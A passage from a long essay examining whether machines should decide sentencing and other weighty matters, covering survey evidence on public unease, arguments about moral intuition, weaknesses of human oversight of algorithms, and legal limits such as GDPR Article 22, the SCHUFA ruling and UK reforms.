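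Participants tended to object more if they thought the machine couldn't think or feel. Yet a computer that spoke expressively and said it had emotions was not significantly more acceptable than one with a flat voice, perhaps because most listeners didn't believe it had much feeling. Or people may worry more about a machine's independence than about its lack of feeling. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,702 people in which describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem more threatening than describing it as sentient did.

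People distrust machines at some tasks but not others. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, on questions such as how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also watched it beat the human forecaster. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). When people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, they changed their estimates more if they thought the advice they received came from an algorithm than if they thought the same advice came from other people.

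These tasks had clear standards, so anyone who ignored the better forecaster was making a mistake about accuracy. People seem to see moral decisions differently. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports that 302 participants were more willing to let AI check whether someone had followed moral rules than to let it make moral decisions. Among those asked about decisions, 52% gave reasons such as the emotion, subjectivity or complexity of moral situations, compared with 33% of those asked about checking. The participants' distinction between checking and deciding resembles Weizenbaum's distinction between calculation and judgment.

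### Robot lovers and robot judges

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) examined a much wider range of uses in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. In a representative sample of 589 Americans, each person rated 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated lowest, at 1.31. Letting it determine criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85, and having a romantic relationship with a robot scored 1.89.

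Participants also ticked which of five qualities applied to each use: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. The researchers could predict 91% of the variation in average acceptability from these answers. Sentencing and robot romance got almost the same acceptability score for different reasons. For sentencing, 91% of participants ticked risk, 62% reduced accountability and 50% unnaturalness. For robot romance, 97% ticked unnaturalness and 12% reduced accountability. Much of the unease about machine sentencing therefore seems to concern faults that a better system might not have.

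People are even more selective about what they hand to AI in their own lives. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various everyday tasks they would hand over if AI could do them completely. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. In nearly a third of the answers about mental health, people wanted AI to do nothing. Many participants wanted AI to do the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

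People also wanted less automation if they feared it would make their lives less fulfilling. That is a good reason for people to write their own poems, but it is irrelevant to whether a court should delegate sentencing, because sentencing isn't meant to fulfil the judge.

### Kass and the wisdom of repugnance

The best-known defence of trusting such feelings comes from the debate about human cloning. In 1967 Lederberg, the geneticist who later reviewed Weizenbaum's book, wrote a newspaper column about the possible benefits of cloning people. Leon Kass, then a young molecular biology researcher, wrote a reply. Thirty years later, after scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, Kass (1998) argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that people's horror at human cloning was itself a reason to ban it.

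Kass asks whether anyone can fully explain what is wrong with incest between a father and his adult daughter. The genetic risks of inbreeding don't fully explain it, since hardly anyone would change their mind if the couple couldn't have children. People are surer that incest is wrong than of any explanation, and Kass thinks they are right to be. In such cases, he says, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He accepts that revulsion is not an argument, but he treats widespread revulsion as initial evidence that something is wrong. Anyone who dismisses it as timidity or superstition therefore has to show why.

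Unease about AI is less widespread than horror at incest. In the surveys behind *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed AI outright, depending on the use. By Kass's own standard, such limited unease is weak evidence. His argument would apply better to sentencing without human review, which Eriksson's participants rated close to the bottom of the scale.

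People can also defend intuition while accepting that it can be explained. The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire commander who felt that something was wrong and ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and the commander had noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet for the small fire he could see. He had good reasons but could not put them into words at the time. Klein and Daniel Kahneman later argued that people can rely on intuitions like this only if they have practised in a fairly regular environment and have found out when they were wrong.

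Nobody has had that sort of practice with machine judges, but people have plenty of experience of officials who avoid responsibility. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) suggests that giving a morally weighty decision to a machine with no subjective experience "seems like cheating", partly because the people in charge can escape guilt and regret. Susienka argues that somebody must bear the moral weight of a decision, which states much the same intuition in a form that others can examine. Unease can therefore point towards a reason before anyone has stated it, but once someone has, people can judge the argument directly and the feeling adds little.

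### Explaining the feeling away

People have often felt disgust at things that harmed nobody. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. Many of the earlier opponents would have said that they simply knew such marriages were wrong. Kass concedes that people now calmly accept some things they once found repugnant, though he adds that this is not always an improvement. *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis and sympathetic to this way of thinking, also describes such sentiments as "not always reliable". Neither gives a way to tell in advance which feelings are wise.

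The philosopher Peter Singer tries to discredit some moral intuitions by explaining where they come from. Most people would switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer draws on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues, which linked dilemmas like the footbridge to stronger emotional activity. Singer argues that human ancestors lived in small groups where people could only hurt one another at close range, so they evolved a strong reaction against doing so, but had no chance to evolve one to switches. He concludes that the intuition is no reason to treat the two cases differently, because it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with a push or a switch.

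Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Emotional reactions are like the automatic settings and work well in situations that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for. He thinks people should switch to manual mode and reason through unfamiliar moral problems. A machine that sentences defendants is a very unfamiliar problem, so he would advise giving the first reaction to it little weight.

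The philosopher Selim Berker argued that brain scans and evolution may explain why people react differently to a push and a switch, but they can't show that the difference between the two acts is morally irrelevant. Singer has to make a moral judgment to reach that conclusion, and critics can ask why his judgment deserves more trust than the intuition he rejects.

The same problem arises with machines. Bigman and Gray explain people's aversion to machine decisions partly by their belief that machines lack minds. That explanation discredits the aversion only if it doesn't matter whether a judge has a mind. If Susienka or Véliz is right that it does matter, people have a good reason for their aversion.

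The surveys of moral opposition to AI do more damage to the feeling's credibility, because a single general attitude best explained people's views of quite different uses. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists these uses as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. A reaction to what courts owe defendants should have little to do with how someone feels about computer-generated pictures. Strong opponents usually gave practical reasons, but most opponents said that practical benefits would not change their minds. Some of them probably found their reasons after they already had the feeling.

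Huq suspects that people's preference for human decisions may fade as they get used to machines. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it, with a correlation of 0.22. But people who already accept AI are more likely to use it, so the correlation doesn't show that experience changed anyone's mind.

Even if the unease fades, it may still have been justified. Kass quotes Dostoevsky's line that "man gets used to everything". In 1972 he warned that new reproductive technologies would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage, and he thinks people's resistance has since been weakened. Others would say that people watched test-tube babies grow up healthy and loved, and learned that many of their fears were mistaken. If people come to accept machine judges, their new attitude deserves more trust than the old one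 if it comes from seeing how the machines treat defendants, but not if it comes only from being unable to remember anything else.

### Imagining a good machine

People can ask whether their unease persists when they imagine a machine without the usual faults, instead of waiting to see whether the feeling fades. They could imagine, for example, a sentencing machine that makes fewer mistakes than judges and gives defendants a clear, accurate explanation of how it reached the sentence, with a named official who answers for every result and can correct it.

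If the unease disappears when we imagine a machine without error, secrecy or a lack of accountability, it was a response to those faults. It would then support only a contingent limit, though it would still be a useful warning about any real machine that had them. If the unease remains, it may be a response to something that only a principled limit can protect, but it may also be a feeling that no facts could change. Its persistence alone therefore does not show that it is right.

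Most people in Bigman and Gray's comparison chose the more accurate computer despite their unease. The other 28% preferred a doctor whose decisions went wrong five times as often. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports a similar result from Simon Friis and James Riley's survey of 2,357 American adults. Participants supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI did the job better than people and cost less. Even then, they rejected automation for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These jobs depend on personal relationships much more than a judge's does, so the survey doesn't show how people would feel about a very good machine judge.

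Some of the remaining resistance affects behavior. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which earlier participants returned, some more than a year and a half later, to do a task in which using AI would help them. People whose moral opposition was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less. They were evidently willing to give up a benefit for their principles, though people can do that for mistaken principles too.

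There is much less evidence about explanations. In four studies with 2,604 people, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people distrust artificial moral advisers that reason in a utilitarian way. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* concludes that trust depends on the kind of moral reasoning as well as on accuracy. A clear explanation might therefore increase people's unease if a defendant learned from it that the machine had added up the benefits of jailing him.

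None of these experiments described a machine with someone properly accountable for its decisions. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery, and 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer. But a doctor who takes advice still makes the decision, so the result shows what people prefer to delegation, not whether accountability would make delegation acceptable.

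Surveys that don't specify how well the machine performs are irrelevant to the test. These include Wheeler's questions about everyday tasks, Eriksson's acceptability ratings and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study that asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone could agree because they think no machine should ever have that power, or because they were imagining one that makes mistakes.

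Even in a well-designed experiment, people may not believe the scenario they are given. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, secretly, using two forms of contraception, and suffer no harm. Many condemned them but struggled to say why, often mentioning dangers that the story had ruled out. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many people didn't believe the siblings would escape harm. Likewise, someone who reads that a computer is right 95% of the time may privately doubt it, so what looks like an objection in principle may be an ordinary worry about mistakes.

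A better experiment would describe a human judge and a machine with the same error rate, equally good explanations and the same official responsible for the result, then ask participants whether they believed the description. It could also vary the stakes. If participants who believed the description still objected to a machine that sent people to prison, but not to one that issued parking fines, their unease would look like a response to what a court owes a defendant. If they objected equally to both, it would look more like a dislike of machines.

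## Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

If sentencing should stay with people but machines may issue parking fines, somebody has to decide which other decisions belong in each group, either in advance or as each case comes up. A legislature could forbid machine sentencing outright, or it could tell courts to delegate only where that is compatible with a fair trial and leave them to work out what this means for each new system.

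Lawyers would call the ban a rule and the instruction to the courts a standard. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. Whoever writes a rule does most of the thinking in advance, while a standard leaves most of it to whoever applies it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the choice as a standing dilemma for judges, social workers and other officials who deal with the public. Rules help them treat people alike but leave less room for the discretion that lets them respond to unusual circumstances.

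A rule about who decides can be strict even when the decisions themselves call for flexible judgment. A legislature might allow only people to sentence offenders because it wants judges to keep applying a loose standard.

### What a fixed boundary protects

People can know a rule beforehand and check whether anyone has broken it. If the law forbids machine sentencing, an appeal court can overturn a machine's sentence without hearing experts argue about software. If the law only requires a fair trial, each challenge starts a new argument about a new system, and few defendants can afford to bring one.

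A fixed rule may also slow the gradual loss of human control, because an official who objects to removing another check can at least cite the rule. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an "accountability-capability paradox", in which a system's better performance increases the pressure to leave decisions to it and makes it harder for anyone to second-guess. One of its examples is Robodebt, the Australian system that sent out flawed debt notices. Officials had removed human review of the notices step by step, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

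Rules can also erode. In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a program at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, flagged claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and that the company's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the claims were worth. Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payments.

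If ProPublica is right, the rule remained in place but the review it required did not happen. That suggests a ban on machines is harder to evade than a requirement to involve a person, because outsiders can more easily find out whether a company uses a program than whether a doctor is actually considering a case.

Fixed rules also protect people who misjudge how much they rely on a machine. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI with other tools. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, and a radiologist can see when a patient's breathing is about to spoil a scan. AI systems seldom give such warnings, so users don't know when to doubt them. An experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive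 to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the effect of a usually reliable adviser remains unknown.

Relying on software can also weaken people's skills. Buijsman and his colleagues cite auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software and did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced peers. Using a machine may likewise dull the sense of danger an official needs to judge, file by file, whether it is safe to leave the decision to the machine. Deciding in advance which files to leave to it avoids depending on that sense in each case.

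### Covering too much and too little

Every rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. A ban on machine sentencing might stop a program from correcting a prisoner's release date after a clerk added up the sentence wrongly. But it wouldn't affect a program that set bail, or one that wrote the report every judge copied. Cases like that of Aristotle's man with the iron ring will also arise under any law about machines, and nobody can predict what they will be.

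Fixed rules can also outlast the reasons for them. If a legislature had banned machine sentencing because COMPAS used only a few facts about each defendant, that reason would not apply to a system that used the whole case file. Only contingent limits, which depend on the current shortcomings of machines, have this problem, although supporters of a principled limit may still have drawn it in the wrong place.

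A standard adapts more easily than a fixed rule, but somebody has to apply it, often the same agency that will save money if the decision is automated. People who distrust that agency may reasonably prefer a fixed rule, even though they know it will sometimes give bad results.

### Four ways to draw the line

One proposal is to bar machines from making irreversible decisions. That would rule out automated killing, but it would also rule out automatic emergency braking. A car that detects a child in the road has a fraction of a second to brake, and someone may die if it makes the wrong choice. Hardly anyone wants it to wait for the driver's approval, because the delay could do as much irreversible harm as a mistake. Automatic braking is acceptable largely because engineers can agree beforehand on what the car should do and test whether it does it. Irreversibility is a good reason to check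 a decision before it takes effect, since an appeal would come too late, but it doesn't mean that a person has to make the decision.

Others would reserve every use of state coercion for humans. A parking fine is coercive, since a driver who refuses to pay may eventually lose property. Yet a camera and a database can issue one without wronging anybody, provided that the driver can contest it, because the sum is small and the facts are simple. Small sums aren't always safe, however, because Robodebt also consisted of automated demands for money. The criterion also misses some grave decisions, such as which patient gets a hospital's last intensive-care bed, because the hospital isn't coercing anyone.

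Moor's one remaining limit, that machines should not choose people's basic values, is harder to refute by example. It has to apply to adopting values rather than suggesting them, since a machine could draft a list of priorities for a parliament to debate. But the limit is narrow. It would allow a machine to sentence defendants or select targets by values that people had chosen, and most defenders of limits want to reserve those decisions for people. Extending the limit to every trade-off between values would forbid nearly all delegation, including automatic braking.

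A fourth criterion would reserve for humans the decisions where informed people disagree about what counts as a right answer. It covers sentencing well, but people also disagree about which song should follow another, and few mind if a program picks one. The criterion also leaves out verdicts, which many people would still want a jury to reach. Either Eric Loomis drove the car in the drive-by shooting or he didn't, so a verdict on that charge would have been right or wrong, even if it was hard to tell which.

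Combining the criteria removes some of these counterexamples. A prison sentence is coercive, contested and partly irreversible, because nobody can give back the years, whereas the fine is only coercive and the song only contested. But a rule that required all three conditions would let machines allocate the hospital bed and deliver the verdict. Lawmakers might do better to list the reserved decisions where everyone can see them and treat the criteria as reasons for adding to the list, though it would still be imperfect.

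### The non-delegable core

Engin and her colleagues use similar criteria, but a decision needs to meet only one of them. Their "non-delegable core" contains governing decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. For each of these, they say, a person must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", and supervising from a distance or reviewing the result isn't enough. They argue that only a person can answer for such a decision, so the limit is one of principle and doesn't depend on machines deciding badly.

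Braking in a private car falls outside the core because it isn't an act of government. The parking fine seems to fall inside, because meeting one criterion is enough. Engin and colleagues mention a threshold for coercive power, which a fine might not reach, but they leave others to work out the boundary in each field. Until somebody does, an official can't tell from the principle whether a parking camera is allowed, so the core works more like a standard than a rule, despite its firm wording.

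They answer three objections. The first is that people already make the machine's decisions by writing the rules it follows. They reply that core decisions are those for which nobody can write adequate rules in advance. This is a good reply for sentencing, but it fails for coercive or irreversible decisions where the rules do settle the answer, so it supports only one of the four criteria. The second objection is that another AI could check the first. They respond that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that machines can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but say that it improves what the system does without changing who answers for it.

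Their own account of older governments raises a further difficulty. They say a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under their authority, but no minister was present at most of those decisions. If responsibility could pass upwards through thousands of civil servants, it might also pass through a machine. A possible reply is that a civil servant was present each time and could explain the decision or refuse to make it. But that reply depends on the civil servant doing more than Cigna's doctors apparently did.

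Engin and her colleagues also apply the idea to patterns of decisions. Removing one post from a social media site matters little, but millions of removals can narrow public debate. In such cases, they want people to monitor the overall pattern rather than each removal.

### When a person approves what a machine recommends

A rule that "a human decides" is hard to write into law because a person can approve a recommendation without considering it. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Cigna's doctors could presumably have refused to sign, but they didn't see the files, and the company sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

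Lawmakers could look for something easier to measure. Green found official guidance that treats a decision as automated if the human reviewer agrees with the machine too often. Yet a reviewer ought to agree with a good machine nearly every time, so a quota of disagreements would make people reject sound advice. A minimum time for each case would be easy to enforce, but a reviewer could spend that time without considering the case. Having reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's would be more informative, because anyone could then compare the two. But this takes about as much work as having no machine, so an agency trying to save money would resist it.

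The problem is growing as AI agents take on long tasks by themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading what they approve because an agent keeps asking for permission. They also warn of a feedback loop, since developers may use people's responses to train later systems.

### How well people oversee machines

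Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect and, worse, that the policies reassure the public about tools that agencies should never have adopted.

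People can fail by trusting a machine too much or by overriding it badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode their risk tools, frequently to detain people the tool would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

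Green finds a contradiction in Loomis's case too. The Wisconsin court accepted the score partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without it. But the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, all the court's worries about secrecy and bias still apply.

Newer research also finds human oversight weak. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*), 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a program that either ignored gender and nationality or favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had, yet they followed the biased one as readily as the fair one. A conference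 abstract by the same team puts the rate at 55%. Someone choosing at random would agree with the advice about half the time, so participants were far from following it blindly, but their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less worried about judges. They found no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, and in one study the tool's influence declined over time.

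In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. In three studies, the final answers were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians, both before and after they saw its answer. The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

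In a study of knee scans with a simulated AI, radiologists seemed more stubborn than deferential. They were right 76% of the time on their own and 77% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Radiologists who had been right kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where the AI was wrong, but those who had been wrong switched to the right answer in only 46 of the 284 cases where the AI was right.

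People may be able to learn when to trust a machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies in which people using AI had on average done worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only ten of the studies told participants whether their answers were correct. When participants received this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, people and AI together tended to beat either alone, though the estimate is very uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse. Doctors can often get such feedback from later tests, but judges can't get it for the sentences they give. Human oversight is therefore likely to remain hardest to improve for the contested decisions where people most want it.

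### Committing in advance

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, reaches the more radical conclusion that people should sometimes stop overseeing AI. He says that people with an AI adviser mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so ignore its advice when it would help most. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows he won't be able to resist the Sirens' song, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Himmelreich thinks that decision-makers who know their limits should similarly commit in advance to defer to AI. If they don't, other people may make the commitment for them.

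The knee scans support him, because radiologists who had committed to following the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time instead of 77%. But in another of the seven studies, specialists diagnosing colorectal lesions were right 77% of the time on their own and 80% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The same commitment would have lowered their accuracy by seven percentage points. It makes sense only for someone who already knows that the machine is better at this kind of case. It would have been a mistake in the field trial of pretrial advice, where the risk tool did worse than the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that a language model also did worse than the judge there.

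*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, supports Himmelreich less than it first seems to. The theorem covers any fixed formula that turns well-calibrated predictions from two or more sources into a yes or no. Unless the formula practically always follows the same source, it will sometimes do worse than the least accurate of them. Always following the person would avoid this problem just as well as always following the machine.

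Precommitment can therefore support either side. A judge who fears gradually coming to copy the score could have a clerk remove it from every file, and a legislature could require all judges to do so. The choice depends partly on whether people tend to trust the machine too much, as London's police did, or themselves too much, as the radiologists did.

Odysseus chose his own restraint, but Himmelreich would let others impose it, which raises the question of who may do so. A hospital can reasonably require its radiologists to obey the machine, since the scan is for the patient's benefit and not theirs. But if Susienka is right that defendants have a claim to a human judge, a judge who promises to obey the machine gives away something that belongs to the defendant.

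*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a looser commitment, in which people defer to the machine but stop at set points to check whether it is mistaken or working outside its field. In Meehl's standard example, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, people who are free to make such exceptions tend to make too many.

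### Between a ban and a free choice

Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to delegate. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win approval after public review. This is in effect a rebuttable presumption against the algorithm, and its strength depends on what the agency must show to rebut it. If greater accuracy is enough, the limit is only contingent, though the procedure is demanding. If the agency must also show that the sentences a machine sets are right, it may never succeed, because there is no agreed way to measure that, and the presumption would then be a ban in practice.

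A right to opt out doesn't force a human decision on anyone, but it is worth little if the human service gets worse. Once most people accept the machine, the agency has a reason to cut staff, and anyone who opts out waits longer for an official with less practice. Many people will also never use a right that takes effort. Cigna, for example, expected only 5% of patients to appeal against its batch denials. A law could instead give everyone a human decision unless they asked for the machine. This would protect people who do nothing, but it would save much less money.

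A ban with a review date addresses the complaint that fixed rules become outdated. A legislature might forbid machine sentencing for ten years, so that courts could not reopen the question whenever budgets were tight. If the legislature did nothing at the end of that period and the ban lapsed, machine sentencing could begin without anyone having voted for it. If the ban continued instead, the review date might mean very little. The ban would also make it harder to gather evidence for the review, unless courts ran a machine on real cases and sealed its answers until the judges had passed sentence. A review date is less useful to people who consider the limit a matter of principle.

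For everyone else, there is a practical reason to begin with the ban rather than with a ten-year trial of machine sentencing. A country can lift a ban quickly, but if it comes to regret the trial, it may no longer have enough judges who know how to sentence.

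## Limits written into law

Few lawmakers have banned machine decisions completely. The best-known civilian limit, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bans them with broad exceptions. It descends from a 1978 French law, which Yuval Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* identifies as the first to contain the idea.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them "similarly significantly". Its preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

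A company or public body may leave a significant decision to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

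The preamble is mostly about mistakes and discrimination, and under it companies should use sound statistics and correct inaccurate data. Those concerns depend on how well the machines work. The chance to give one's own view is based on a different argument, about participation, which Huq considered and found weak. Someone who thinks no machine should ever make such decisions would object to the exceptions, since a customer can give up the protection by consenting and a parliament can remove it for everyone by passing a law.

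A separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice, so Article 22 would not have covered Eric Loomis even if he had lived in Europe. Article 11 of that directive forbids solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. An EU country could pass a law with that safeguard to let a machine sentence offenders, and the law would not breach Article 11, though it might breach the right to a fair trial.

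Versions of the right elsewhere vary considerably. Shany notes that China's 2021 privacy law lets people demand an explanation and reject a decision that a machine made alone. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty that still lacked enough ratifications to take effect when he wrote in 2023, protects people from such a decision only if their views were not considered.

### When a score counts as the decision

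The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the judgment as the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how much each counted. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

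The Court rejected that last point, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. As for the effect on OQ, the referring German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. The Court concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

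The court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The Court considers how much the outcome depends on the machine. By that test, a risk score in sentencing would count as the decision in the court where the judge always follows it, but not in Loomis's case if the score really made no difference to his sentence.

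The Court could rely on the German court's finding that lenders depend heavily on the score, but in other cases someone will have to prove that dependence, and a high refusal rate alone won't be enough. Oddly, under this test the law is also more likely to treat a score as a decision and restrict it if the score predicts repayment well, because banks then have more reason to follow it.

The Court also settled that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the article's wording suggests a right that people have to claim for themselves and Shany calls it an opt-out. In terms of the three forms that *The right to human decision* distinguishes, Article 22 excludes machines by default and provides a right to contest where an exception allows them. The Court added that any national law authorising machine decisions must also include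 the right to contest, a requirement the article does not spell out.

SCHUFA therefore needed an exception to keep scoring people this way. German law had a section on credit scores, but the German court doubted that it was enough, because the section regulated how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice went further on secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which the maker of COMPAS never had to do for Loomis. The regulator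 or court then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new British rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a conditional permission. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception. Under its explanatory wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also make it.

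The Commission's reading could bring most automated lending under the contract exception. If "necessary" instead means that only a machine could do the job, the exception covers almost nothing, because a bank employee can nearly always decide on a loan.

The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. National governments seem to have agreed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that by March 2026 their draft no longer included the proposal to weaken Article 22. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR changes still in the governments' draft, and none concerned Article 22.

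The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the Parliament to have its position in February 2027. At the end of 2026, Article 22 therefore still has its original wording, though the Parliament could revive the Commission's version.

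Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already made a change of this kind. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. The British GDPR now allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It still prohibits fully automating significant decisions that use sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or, in some cases, a contract or the law requires the decision.

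The change moves the burden onto the individual. The EU rule requires a company to find an exception before it automates a decision, while the British rule usually lets the company go ahead and leaves it to anyone who dislikes the result to object. This fits Lobel's view that law should not favour human decisions by default, but it offers little protection to people who don't know how to object or lack the time.

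Unlike the EU's, the British articles define "solely". A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. On that definition, the doctors who reportedly signed Cigna's denials in batches would hardly count as meaningfully involved. But the minister responsible can declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular arrangements are or are not meaningful. A government that wanted to automate more could therefore declare a weak form of review meaningful without changing the Act.

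### Bans and oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a machine made the decision alone, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to what people use them for. The AI Act bans a few uses and puts conditions on a much longer list of "high-risk" ones, including credit scoring, recruitment, marking exams, deciding on welfare benefits and helping judges apply the law.

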